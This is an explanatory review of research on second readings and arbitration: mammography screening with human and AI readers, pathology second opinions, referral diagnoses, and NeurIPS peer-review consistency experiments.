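The Dutch programme offers a cleaner test because it recalled every woman on whom its readers disagreed. Further tests showed which women had cancer, so researchers could have a third radiologist arbitrate afterwards and check how many cancers would have been missed. *Discrepant screening mammography assessments* (2015) did this for 84,927 mammograms from the same programme that alternated between blinded and unblinded second readings. After blinded readings, arbitration would have cut recalls from 3.4% to 2.2% of women and sensitivity from 83.2% to 76.0%. It would have spared about 16 women a needless recall for each additional cancer missed.

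Adding arbitration to blinded reading would have cancelled the whole gain in sensitivity from blinding, leaving sensitivity equal to that of unblinded reading without arbitration. The recall rate would still have been lower than with unblinded reading (2.2% against 2.8%). The study's conclusion was that arbitration after blinded reading is undesirable, but a programme with too few clinic appointments might reasonably choose it to reduce recalls.

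The number of cancers missed because of arbitration seems to depend on which disagreements go to the arbitrator. In *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues studied only disagreements in which the recalling reader had low suspicion. Arbitrating those lowered the recall rate without lowering cancer detection or sensitivity. In another Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, double reading with a consensus discussion found 37 more cancers than single reading, and the discussion dismissed just one interval cancer that the first reader had flagged.

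### Replacing the second reader with AI

An AI system makes different mistakes from a human reader, so using one changes which cases go to arbitration. Several earlier studies simulated arbitration between a human and an AI system, using assumptions about how the arbitrators would decide. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) had real readers arbitrate.

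The study used the records of 50,000 women from two London centres, most of them screened in 2016. Excluding women whose images a Google AI system could not process, and a few with unclear records, left 45,602. The human arm paired the first reader's original decision with the second reader's, while the AI arm paired it with the Google system's output. Each woman counted in both arms. Twenty-two accredited readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases under their own centre's rule. One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, and the other sent every recall.

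The arbitrators looked at the current and previous images before they saw any opinions. In the human arm, they then saw both readers' notes. In the AI arm, they saw the first reader's notes and the boxes that the AI system had drawn around suspicious areas, but no score for how suspicious each area was.

The researchers counted a woman as positive if she had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months of the mammogram, which made the sensitivity figures look poor. Original screening had found the cancer in only 352 of the 723 positive women, a sensitivity of 49%. Another 136 had interval cancers, and 235 had cancers found at the next routine screen, three years later. The long follow-up let the researchers check whether the AI system had flagged cancers years before they were diagnosed.

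These are the numbers of women whom at least one reader recalled before arbitration and the numbers still recalled afterward, calculated from the published percentages.

| Women recalled | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cancer (44,879) | 3,904 | 1,571 | 5,296 | 1,436 |
| Cancer found at original screening (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
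| Interval cancer (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Cancer found at next screen (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |

In the AI arm, arbitration raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8% but cut sensitivity from 65.4% to 49.2%. It avoided about 3,860 false recalls and lost about 117 positive cases, a ratio of about 33 to 1. Overall accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points.

The arbitrators did not need to be very discriminating to raise accuracy. They overturned 73% of the false recalls and 25% of the correct ones, a ratio of only about 3. But 92% of the recalls in the AI arm were false before arbitration, so any ratio above 0.1 would have raised accuracy. When nearly all recalls are false, almost any reviewer who dismisses most of them will raise accuracy, so accuracy is a poor guide to how well arbitrators handle the few correct ones.

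The arbitrators handled the early findings badly. Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, compared with 15.4% in the human arm. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. Counting interval and next-round cancers together, the AI arm had 73 more early findings than the human arm before arbitration and 10 more after it.

After arbitration, the two arms had nearly the same accuracy. Sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%. Earlier simulations had suggested a larger benefit. Kelly and colleagues, who tested the same system at five services, calculated that replacing the second reader with AI would raise cancer detection by about 18–20% before arbitration. In Warren and colleagues' study, detection after arbitration was 7.8 per 1,000 women with AI and 7.6 without.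 Arbitrations rose by 53% with AI, but the researchers estimate that total reading time would fall by about 40%, because every woman needs a second reading and few need arbitration.

The human arm also shows that different arbitrators can reach different decisions on the same case. All 352 cancers found at the original screening had, by definition, led to a recall. The new pairs saw the same images and a transcript of the same opinions, but dismissed 26 of these cancers. At the centre that arbitrated every recall, they dismissed 18 of 183, or about one in ten, although earlier arbitrators had recalled all of those women. But they also recalled 21 women whose cancers were found only later. Readers in a study know that no patient depends on them, and some of the transcripts did not give the location of the suspicious area, so the dismissal rate may be lower in everyday practice.

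### The 93 overruled recalls

In 93 of the 117 lost cases, the AI system had recalled the woman and the arbitrators had overruled it. In the other 24, only the first human reader had recalled her. Of the 93 women, 13 had cancers found at the original screening, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had cancers found at the next screen.

The arbitrators may have distrusted the AI system, or the signs may have been too faint for any human to confirm. Training and better explanations could fix distrust but would do little about faint signs. Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Google's own account of the research, call for work on both trust and explainability.

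The arbitrators had some distrust of the AI system. In a survey after the study, 15 of 21 chose "somewhat trusted", the second-lowest of five options. Twelve thought the system unreliable when there were earlier images to compare, which it did not analyse, and twelve thought it flagged too many calcium deposits. Arbitrators were dissatisfied with its assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all the cases they arbitrated in the AI arm. But the 87% figure is weak evidence of distrust, since people who have just overruled an assessment will naturally say they are dissatisfied with it.

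The positions of the boxes tell more. Expert readers had marked the true site of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women.

| What the AI system had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer, and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer, along with other areas | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only the wrong places | 36 |

So in 43% of these cases the arbitrators correctly saw no cancer in the box they examined. The recall was right only because the woman had a cancer somewhere else, or would soon have a visible one. Some matches of this kind are bound to occur by chance. The system flagged 7% of women without cancer, and if it had flagged the same share of the 371 women with later cancers, it would have been "right" about 26 of them.

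The arbitrators also could not tell the system's early findings from its false alarms. The system recalled about 105 women with interval or next-round cancers, and the arbitrators overruled 80 of those recalls, or 76%. They overruled 74% of its recalls of women without cancer (2,307 of 3,124), but only about 4% of its recalls for cancers that the original screening had found. General distrust of the system would not produce this pattern by itself, because it should have led the arbitrators to overrule more recalls for these obvious cancers too. But the first human reader had usually recalled the women with obvious cancers as well, so the arbitrators seldom had to rely on the system alone in those cases.

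Reviews of interval cancers support the view that many signs are very faint. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists found no abnormality on 82 of 119 earlier mammograms, even in hindsight. However, the cancers that an AI system flags may be easier to see than average. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviewed 46 cases from screening that builds up the image in slices. Radiologists saw nothing in 12 of the 19 cases with low AI scores, but in only 7 of the 27 with medium or high scores. Even if a reviewer who knows about the cancer can see a sign of it, that sign may still look like thousands of harmless ones to an arbitrator who doesn't know.

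The best evidence that radiologists distrust AI comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with almost 55,000 women. Radiologists held a consensus discussion about every mammogram that either of two radiologists or an AI system had flagged. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by only one radiologist, but only 4.6% of those flagged by only the AI system. Of the women they recalled, 3.4% in the first group and 22% in the second had cancer. The recalls therefore found about 5 cancers for every thousand women flagged by a single radiologist, and about 10 for every thousand flagged by the AI system alone. The radiologists appear to have required stronger evidence to recall a woman flagged by the AI system than one flagged by a colleague. The Strasbourg readers also changed more of an AI system's readings when they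 knew the readings came from AI. But the Swedish researchers point out that signs flagged only by the AI system may be less obvious to a radiologist.

Both explanations are probably partly true, but trusting the AI system more would lead to many more false recalls. If the London arbitrators had accepted every recall by the system, they would have kept the 93 positive cases but added 2,307 false recalls, about 25 for each positive case. Counting only the 48 women in whom the system had marked a cancer in the right place, the ratio is about 48 false recalls per woman. To do better, arbitrators would have to judge which of the system's recalls to trust, and they had little information for doing so. Showing a confidence score for each box, as Warren and colleagues suggest, might help.

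### AI as an extra reader in live screening

The London study could not show what arbitrators do when a woman's care depends on their decision. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, which used an AI system in routine screening in north-east Scotland in 2023. All 10,889 women had the usual double reading, with a third reader for disagreements, and none of these readers saw the AI system's opinion. When the system recommended recalling a woman whom the usual process had not recalled, two or three senior readers reviewed her case again with the system's outlines visible.

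Of the 1,345 women for whom this happened, the senior readers recalled 55 (4.1%) and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found in the usual way. Seven of the 11 were invasive, and three of the other four were high-grade. In four of the 11 cases, someone had raised a suspicion and a human arbitrator had rejected it in ordinary arbitration, but a second arbitration with the AI system's outline reversed the decision.

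The seniors settled 63% of the cases within 30 seconds, even though they had been told to recall women with subtle changes as well as clearly suspicious ones. Their reasons for dismissing the other 1,290 help to explain what "too faint" means in practice. They saw no lesion in only 2.4% of these cases. In 53.6% the area had not changed notably since the previous mammogram, and in 30.2% it looked benign. So they could usually see what the system had outlined but judged it harmless.

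Comparing mammograms with older images normally helps readers dismiss false alarms, but it may mislead them about slow-growing cancers, which can look much the same three years apart. The London results are consistent with this. Three-quarters of the 93 overruled women had previous images, compared with half of all women arbitrated in the AI arm. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,290 dismissed Scottish women had cancer, because de Vries and colleagues do not have the three-year follow-up data.

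*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) tested a different product on 15,356 women in Germany. Any case that a radiologist or the software flagged went to a consensus conference of the two readers and a programme director. The software added 861 cases to the conference's 1,403. As a result, the conference recalled 149 more women and found 10 more cancers, which raised detection by 9.5%.

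| | GEMINI, Scotland | German study |
|---|---|---|
| Women flagged by AI only | 1,345 | 861 |
| Recalled after review | 55 (4.1%) | 149 (17.3%) |
| Cancers found | 11 | 10 |
| Cancers per 1,000 flags | 8 | 12 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 20% | 6.7% |

The German conference recalled four times the share of flagged women, but found only about one and a half times as many cancers per flag. Each study had 10 or 11 cancers, and the two used different software at different thresholds, so even the difference in cancers found may be chance. The comparison suggests, as the London figures do, that an arbitrator who recalls more women finds some extra cancers and causes a great many extra false alarms.

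The German study also can't show how many cancers its conference wrongly dismissed, because Lehnen and colleagues counted a woman as free of cancer if the conference decided against further tests. Any such mistake was recorded as a correct dismissal, which is why the combination of two readers and software has a sensitivity of 100% in the study. The nine invasive cancers that only the software found were all of a type that tends to grow slowly, which makes overdiagnosis a concern. The software also missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four of the aggressive triple-negative type, so Lehnen and colleagues want to keep both human readers.

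### What an arbitrator can confirm

In the London study, replacing a human reader with an AI system sent many more early cancers to arbitration but left the final result almost unchanged. Errors that human readers share help explain why. When the first reader clears a woman and the AI system recalls her, a human arbitrator decides, and is likely to miss the same things as the first reader. Arbitrators tend to uphold only the findings they can see themselves, so a reader who can detect something others can't will usually be overruled.

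One way to avoid this problem is to use the AI system's opinion before readers disagree. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of 105,915 women, software decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them. *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (epocrates, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading. This rate should fall if the software helps readers catch cancers earlier. It was 12% lower with AI support, but the uncertainty ranges from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Sensitivity was clearly higher with AI support (80.5% against 73.8%).

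Another way is to get evidence that the arbitrators don't have. Warren and colleagues mention giving some women extra imaging or an earlier follow-up appointment, and sending women straight to further tests, without arbitration, when the AI system's confidence is very high. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest screening women again after one year if the readers disagreed and the women were dismissed after the consensus discussion. In Norway, that would have meant about 79 extra screens for every woman later diagnosed with cancer within two years, and some of those cancers would still have been invisible at the extra screen.

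## Second opinions on biopsies and referred patients

Outside screening programmes, second opinions are usually given because someone asks for one. A family doctor refers a puzzling patient to a specialist, a patient with cancer asks another hospital to look at the case, or a pathologist (a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue) passes a difficult slide to a colleague. Hospitals that give second opinions often publish the share of diagnoses they changed, which can be alarmingly high.

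Van Such, Lohr and colleagues (2017), in *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals*, studied 286 patients whom primary-care clinicians had referred to the Mayo Clinic, an academic hospital in Minnesota. The referral diagnosis and the final one were the same for only 12% of them. The final diagnosis was more precise for 66% and distinctly different for 21%. The Mayo Clinic announced in a press release that as many as 88% of patients who come for a second opinion go home with a new or refined diagnosis, and it treated the changes as a measure of diagnostic error. The Philadelphia Inquirer went further in *20 percent of patients with serious conditions are first misdiagnosed, study says*, telling readers that 12% of the patients had arrived with correct diagnoses.

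American cancer centres also report high rates of disagreement with first opinions. In South Carolina, specialists changed the diagnosis of 43% of 70 women with breast cancer (Garcia, Spruill and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of a Second Opinion for Breast Cancer Patients*). At the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, radiologists disagreed with 27% of 400 outside readings of breast ultrasound scans (Weinfurtner, Mallory and Bermudez, 2022, *Repeat Breast Ultrasound Demonstrates Utility with Added Cancer Detection*). *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) reviewed 60 publications on second opinions that cancer patients had sought themselves, and found changes in diagnosis, treatment or prognosis in up to 69% of cases.

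### Changed diagnoses and corrected ones

A changed diagnosis is a reversal, and a count of reversals includes the mistaken ones. These studies also have problems of their own.

Primary-care clinicians refer patients to Mayo largely because they don't know what is wrong. If a family doctor refers someone with unexplained tiredness and a specialist finds thyroid disease, the diagnosis has become more precise, but nobody has corrected a mistake. The 88% includes all such cases.

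How often a second opinion changes the first depends heavily on who asks for it and why. In one American study of prostate biopsies that Jahanzeb cites, the second opinion changed 41% of diagnoses when a urologist had requested it and 25% when the patient had. At Moffitt, radiologists disagreed with 15% of the earlier readings for patients who already had a cancer diagnosis and 44% of those for other patients. Rates can be far lower when a hospital rereads every case. *Clinical impact of routine second-opinion reading* (2026) describes a Dutch network that reread the whole-body scans of all patients newly diagnosed with invasive bladder cancer. The second reading meaningfully changed the assigned stage in 5.5% of patients and the treatment in 3.7%. The paper argues that earlier studies overestimated the effect because they looked at requested reviews.

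Another problem is that the second doctor often has new evidence. Of the 30 women in South Carolina whose diagnosis changed, new biopsies found further cancer in 16, and pathologists interpreted the slides of the other 14 differently. The 16 are real corrections, but the first hospital might have found the same cancers if it had ordered the same tests. For example, 12 of the 70 women had arrived without an ultrasound of the armpit, and such scans helped to find cancer in the lymph nodes of five women.

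The results at Moffitt were similar. The reviewing radiologists disagreed with the outside report in 108 cases, but in 101 of these the disagreement was a request to repeat the scan. Ten patients had additional cancers, which in nine of them were found only with a new scan. The repeat scans also led to 18 biopsies that found no cancer, and spared ten other patients a biopsy. Weinfurtner and colleagues followed up the patients they had reassured and, among those who stayed in their care, found no cancer at the site in question after three years. Few studies of second opinions include this kind of follow-up.

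Most of these studies treat the second opinion as the truth, which is their most serious problem. Van Such and colleagues compared the referral diagnosis with Mayo's final one and counted Mayo's as correct every time, so they could not detect cases where Mayo wrongly overturned a correct diagnosis. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that only a tumour's later behaviour could show which pathologist had read it correctly, but they did not follow the tumours.

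Some changes may well be for the worse. In a survey of American men with early prostate cancer, also in Jahanzeb's review, urologists recommended surgery to 71% at the first opinion and 91% at the second, including men with low-risk disease. Many low-risk prostate cancers grow so slowly that surgery does more harm than good. Researchers who counted changed recommendations would still have treated these changes as evidence for second opinions.

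### Combining independent readings

To tell how many changes are corrections, researchers need a reference standard that is separate from both opinions. *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) used a panel of three experienced breast pathologists, who read 240 biopsies separately and then agreed on a diagnosis for each. The possible diagnoses were benign, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer but can signal a higher risk of it), ductal carcinoma in situ and invasive cancer.

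Next, 115 practising pathologists from eight states each read 60 of the biopsies, using one slide per case and without seeing anyone else's opinion. The researchers then simulated reviews by taking every possible ordered set of three pathologists who had read the same slide, about 5.1 million sets. If the first two agreed, their diagnosis was final. If they disagreed, the third reading was added and the majority diagnosis was final. If all three differed, the final diagnosis was the one of middle severity.

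A single pathologist disagreed with the panel in 24.7% of cases. When every case got a second opinion, the disagreement rate fell to 18.1%. Readings that were too severe fell from 9.9% to 6.0% of all cases, and readings that were too mild fell from 14.8% to 12.1%.

The published agreement rates also allow a rough estimate of how many changes were corrections. Two pathologists gave the same diagnosis 70.4% of the time, and all three differed 5.1% of the time. At those rates, the procedure would change about 156 of every 1,000 first diagnoses. Errors fell by 66, so at most about 111 of those changes were corrections. The other 45 or more replaced either a correct diagnosis with a wrong one or one wrong diagnosis with another.

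Nearly three in ten changed diagnoses were no improvement, even though the readers were independent and it usually took two of them to overrule the first diagnosis. The procedure was still worthwhile. If none of the changes swapped one error for another, the correction rate was 45% and the wrongful-overturn rate was 6%, giving a ratio of 7.5, above the break-even ratio of 3.

Voting would have done better if the pathologists had made their mistakes independently. If cases were equally difficult and errors were independent, a majority of three readers who are each right 75.3% of the time would be wrong in about 15% of cases at most. The actual figure was 18%, which suggests that the pathologists shared some errors.

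*Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues, 2019) applied the same method to 240 moles and melanomas, with 187 pathologists and five classes of diagnosis. Single readings differed from the panel's diagnosis 47.9% of the time, and second opinions for every case lowered this only to 44.8%.

Both studies deliberately included many difficult cases, so their error rates are much higher than in daily practice. *Second opinion strategies in breast pathology* (2018) used the breast readings to estimate results for the United States. It estimated that 92.2% of diagnoses would match the panel's without second opinions, and 95.1% would if every patient got one. Second opinions for everyone would therefore remove more than a third of the errors, which is about 3 patients in 100.

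### Reviewing every case or only some

Laboratories can't easily read millions of biopsies twice, so both studies tested cheaper rules.

| First diagnoses that get a second opinion | Breast biopsies misclassified | Skin biopsies misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 47.9% |
| All | 18.1% | 44.8% |
| Those where the pathologist wanted one or laboratory policy required it | 19.2% | 45.3% |
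| Only those in the most serious category | 23.9% | 48.0% |

Pathologists are fairly good at knowing which of their diagnoses to doubt. They wanted a second opinion on 43% of their skin biopsy readings, and reviewing only those (the third row) achieved more than four-fifths of the possible improvement. It lowered misclassification to 45.5%, compared with 44.8% when every reading was reviewed.

Pathologists are not perfect at choosing which cases need a second opinion. Elmore and colleagues found that second opinions also reduced errors among the breast cases that the first pathologist had considered straightforward, though by less. But requiring a second opinion on every case would probably help less than the headline comparison suggests, because pathologists already consult each other. If they get every second opinion that they want or that policy requires, the error rate in this set of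 cases is 19.2%, and reviewing the rest would lower it by only about one percentage point.

About two-thirds of American laboratories have a policy on second opinions, and most of those policies require one for new diagnoses of invasive breast cancer. Reviewing only these diagnoses did worst, with no statistically significant improvement overall, and pathologists had misclassified only 3.9% of the invasive cancers to begin with.

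Getting second opinions on only the most serious skin biopsy diagnoses increased errors for the patients with the most serious disease. Single readings placed 27.9% of the thicker invasive melanomas in a milder class. When only diagnoses of thicker melanoma got a second opinion, the figure rose to 33.6%. The review could not correct a melanoma that the first pathologist had placed in a milder class, because nobody looked at that slide again, but it overturned about 8% of the correct diagnoses of thicker melanoma. It also prevented some thin melanomas from being classed as thick ones, so the total number of errors hardly changed. Arbitrators who see only flagged mammograms likewise cannot catch a cancer that nobody flagged.

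Limiting second opinions to biopsies first diagnosed as atypia, carcinoma in situ or invasive cancer can still make sense if overtreatment is the main worry. In the national estimate for breast biopsies, this rule led to the least overtreatment (1.8%, down from 4.7%). It also had the lowest cost of care in the year after the biopsy, $5.91 billion compared with $6.05 billion without second opinions. Undertreatment was lowest when every biopsy got a second opinion, because some cancers that need treatment are first diagnosed as benign.

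### Specialists and general pathologists

The skin study compared general pathologists with dermatopathologists, who have extra training or certification in diagnosing skin disease from tissue.

| First reading | Second reading | Third reading, if needed | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | None | None | 52.8% |
| General | General | General | 50.1% |
| General | General | Specialist | 46.0% |
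| General | Specialist | Specialist | 40.7% |
| Specialist | None | None | 40.5% |
| Specialist | Specialist | Specialist | 36.7% |

When a generalist read a mole biopsy first, adding a second generalist, and a third to settle disagreements, lowered the error rate by less than 3 percentage points. Using specialists as the second and third readers lowered it by 12 points. But a single specialist was as accurate as a generalist whose work specialists reviewed. A laboratory that can send difficult moles to a specialist may as well do so at the start, since having a generalist read them first adds cost without improving accuracy.

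Experience also mattered for breast biopsies, though less. Pathologists who saw at least ten breast cases a week misclassified 21.5%, compared with 26.4% for those who saw fewer. When the busier pathologists reviewed each other, the rate fell to 14.3%, the lowest of all 12 strategies. This review removed about 7 percentage points of error, more than the 5 points that separated the busier pathologists from their less experienced colleagues. For skin biopsies, the specialist's training made about three times as much difference as review by other specialists.

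### Diagnoses that stay unreliable

Review helped least with the intermediate skin diagnoses, as these shares of misclassified cases show.

| Panel's diagnosis | One reader of either kind | Second opinions for all | Second opinions among specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless or mildly abnormal mole | 7.8% | 3.3% | 7.2% |
| Moderately abnormal mole | 75.3% | 73.0% | 65.0% |
| Severely abnormal mole or melanoma in situ | 59.6% | 57.1% | 41.8% |
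| Thin invasive melanoma | 57.2% | 52.4% | 38.5% |
| Thicker invasive melanoma | 27.9% | 26.0% | 25.4% |

When most readers make the same error, voting can make it more common. Single readers gave too mild a diagnosis for 62.8% of the moderately abnormal moles, and with second opinions this rose to 65.8%. Across all the skin cases, second opinions cut the share of diagnoses that were too severe from 6.3% to 3.1%, but the share that were too mild stayed at about 42%.

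Piepkorn and colleagues explain that these cases are so hard because pathologists judge a mole by features that vary continuously, such as its size, its symmetry and the appearance of its cells. No natural boundary separates a moderately abnormal mole from a severely abnormal one, so each pathologist has to choose a cutoff.

The equivalent in the breast is atypia. Single readers misclassified 52.2% of those cases, the first two readers disagreed on 55.9%, and no strategy brought the error rate below 34%. A Chinese study of laboratory tests for breast cancer, *External quality assessment (EQA) program for the immunohistochemical detection* (Pu, Shui and colleagues, 2019), had similar results. In it, 41 laboratories stained and scored the same tumours for hormone receptors, which help doctors decide whether hormone treatment will work. All the laboratories correctly scored a tumour in which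 most cells had progesterone receptors. For a tumour in which only 1–10% of cells did, 83% gave the wrong score, and 46% were still wrong after a second opinion. This improvement may be overstated, because some of the second readers came from the centres that had set the reference values.

### How far to trust the simulations

In the simulations, the second reader never saw the first diagnosis, but in practice consultants often do. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*, a randomised trial, confirmed that a colleague's diagnosis sways dermatopathologists. The simulated gains could therefore be too high.

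A later experiment suggests that specialists' final diagnoses of skin biopsies are about as accurate when they know earlier readers' opinions as when they read independently. In *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions* (Kerr, Longton and colleagues, 2022), 151 dermatopathologists gave second and third opinions on 100 moles and melanomas, knowing what the earlier readers had said. The final diagnosis matched the panel's in 69.9% of cases, compared with 69.2% when the researchers combined independent readings as before and 65.3% for single readers. The gains and losses from knowing earlier opinions roughly cancelled out, probably because readers who follow a colleague are sometimes following a correct diagnosis.

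Seeing the earlier opinions made agreement less informative. The three readers were unanimous in about 60% of cases when they saw the earlier opinions and 50% when they did not. Based on the published figures, a unanimous diagnosis was wrong about 15% of the time when readers saw the earlier opinions and 12% when they did not. Third readers were also more confident when they agreed with both earlier readers. Agreement among three specialists should therefore reassure a patient somewhat less if the second and third knew what the first had said.

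Other differences from real practice could bias the results in either direction. Real consultants can ask for more slides, order further tests and talk to the first pathologist, all of which should help them. But in Dutch interviews that Jahanzeb cites, cancer specialists admitted they avoided reporting minor disagreements to protect their relationship with the referring doctor.

The harder problem is that the reference standard, the panel's diagnosis, is also an opinion, although a careful one. When most pathologists call a mole milder than the panel does, they may be underestimating it, or the panel may have set its threshold for a more serious diagnosis too low. The simulations cannot show which is true. The skin panels also consisted of specialists in skin pathology, so part of the specialists' advantage may come from having learned the same conventions as the panel rather than from being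 better at recognizing dangerous moles.

Waiting to see what happens to the patient doesn't easily resolve this, because the surgeon usually removes the suspicious tissue. If a patient remains well after an operation for melanoma in situ, the operation may have worked or may have been unnecessary. Kerr and colleagues also point out that many of the errors hardly matter. Calling a moderately abnormal mole mildly abnormal is unlikely to hurt anyone, but other errors clearly could. In their study, sets of three readers assessed one thicker melanoma, with each reader knowing the earlier opinions. Seven of the 16 sets settled on melanoma in situ or something milder, and two of those seven were unanimous.

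### Do patients do better?

Patients' survival would be a better test of second opinions than agreement with a panel, but few researchers have measured it. Jahanzeb found little work on long-term outcomes among the publications up to mid-2024, and most of the newer studies measure something else. A German study, *Improving quality of care for cancer patients through oncological second opinions* (2025), reports that more than two-thirds of patients followed the advice in their second opinion. *Second opinions and pathological review impact the clinical management of patients* (2025) examined the prognosis of people whose bladder cancer got a different stage on review. But everyone in the study had a review, so it can't show how they would have fared without one.

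*Effect of Case Discussion with Expert Centers on Treatment Outcome* (2026) followed about 1,830 patients with cancer of the bile ducts inside the liver, which is usually fatal. Median survival was 8.1 months for patients whose doctors had discussed the case with an expert centre and 2.4 months for the others.

Much of this gap probably comes from differences between the patients that existed before any case was discussed. Doctors are less likely to consult an expert centre about a patient who is close to death, and some patients die before a discussion can happen. Before adjustment, the death rate at any given time was 47% lower among patients whose cases had been discussed. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, the spread of the cancer and whether the patient had needed a bile drain, it was 31% lower. They did not adjust for general fitness, which affects both a doctor's decision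 to seek advice and how long the patient lives. Expert advice may well have helped some of these patients, perhaps by getting them treatment that their own hospital would not have offered, but measuring how much it helped would require a randomised trial.

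## Area chairs and editors who decide over peer reviewers

Before publishing a paper, a scientific journal usually asks two or three experts to review it. An editor picks the reviewers, reads their reports and decides whether to accept the paper, ask for changes or reject it. At larger journals, an associate editor does most of this work and recommends a decision to the editor-in-chief. Editors also reject many papers without consulting reviewers.

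The leading machine-learning conferences are as prestigious in their field as journals, and their papers pass through more levels of review. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023), written by the programme chairs of NeurIPS 2021, describes the process at that conference, one of the largest. Usually three or four reviewers wrote a report on each paper and scored it from 1 to 10. The authors replied, and the reviewers then discussed the paper. An area chair led the discussion, judged the quality of the reviews, recommended a decision and explained it to the authors in a short note called the meta-review. Senior area chairs compared standards across area chairs and discussed borderline papers with them, and the four programme chairs made the final decisions. The conference had more than 8,000 reviewers, 708 area chairs and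 95 senior area chairs for 9,122 papers, or about 13 papers per area chair and 96 per senior area chair.

An area chair, like an unblinded second reader of mammograms, sees the earlier opinions before deciding. But each paper has several reviews, and they often conflict. No test can show which reviewer was right, as a biopsy can for mammogram readers, so most research on area chairs' decisions measures how consistent they are.

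### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS has twice run an experiment in which two separate committees reviewed the same papers. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first as programme chairs in 2014 and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (25.9%), and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

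In 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment by duplicating a random tenth of the submissions, 882 of which were still under review when authors saw their first reviews. Each copy had its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair, who did not know that another copy existed.

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
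| First committee rejected | 96 | 462 |

Authors withdrew the other 118 papers after seeing the reviews. The committees disagreed on 203 of the 882 papers (23.0%), or 26.6% excluding the withdrawn papers. If they had accepted papers by lottery at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of the 882. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%.

Fewer than half of the acceptances may have been mistakes. Suppose that 22.7% of the papers deserved a place, the same share as the committees accepted on average, and that the committees erred independently. The results would then fit if each committee accepted 68% of the deserving papers and 9% of the others. About a third of each committee's acceptances would be mistakes, and each committee would have judged 86% of all the papers correctly. But if some papers misled both committees, the committees were less accurate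 than this, because the errors they shared would count as agreement.

The calculation also assumes that every paper either deserves a place or doesn't, which is doubtful for borderline papers. Area chairs had marked some of their decisions as ones that could go the other way. If those cases count as agreement, the disagreement rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. After the conference, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews, asked about the disagreement, and received answers on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the chairs said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right.

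In some disagreements, one committee had missed an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work that the other had found. The conference accepted a duplicated paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw, and it rejected four papers because of such flaws. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions, so even full agreement among three or four reviewers and their area chair can depend on who they are.

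The committees agreed least about which papers were outstanding. One picked 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists, which is barely better than chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that a more selective conference would probably make more arbitrary decisions. Accepting more papers wouldn't help much either. If the committees had also accepted all the papers they marked as near misses, their decisions would have improved on a lottery by the same proportion.

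Some authors in the experiment replied only to the more favourable set of reviews, which could have made the two committees disagree more often. This happened with 50 papers, but the conference accepted only two of them, so it probably had little effect on the disagreement rate.

### How much of the disagreement comes from area chairs

When a paper gets a different committee, both its reviewers and its area chair change. The NeurIPS experiments therefore can't directly separate their effects, but the scores give some indication.

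Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, the quality that all reviewers saw in the paper, and the reviewer's personal opinion of it. Shared quality and personal opinion each accounted for about half of the variation that remained after the researchers adjusted for harshness. Much of the inconsistency therefore arises before an area chair sees the paper. It may also be hard to remove by choosing reviewers differently. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, examined 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders and found that factors such as the reviewers' similarity, experience and expertise mostly had small effects on agreement.

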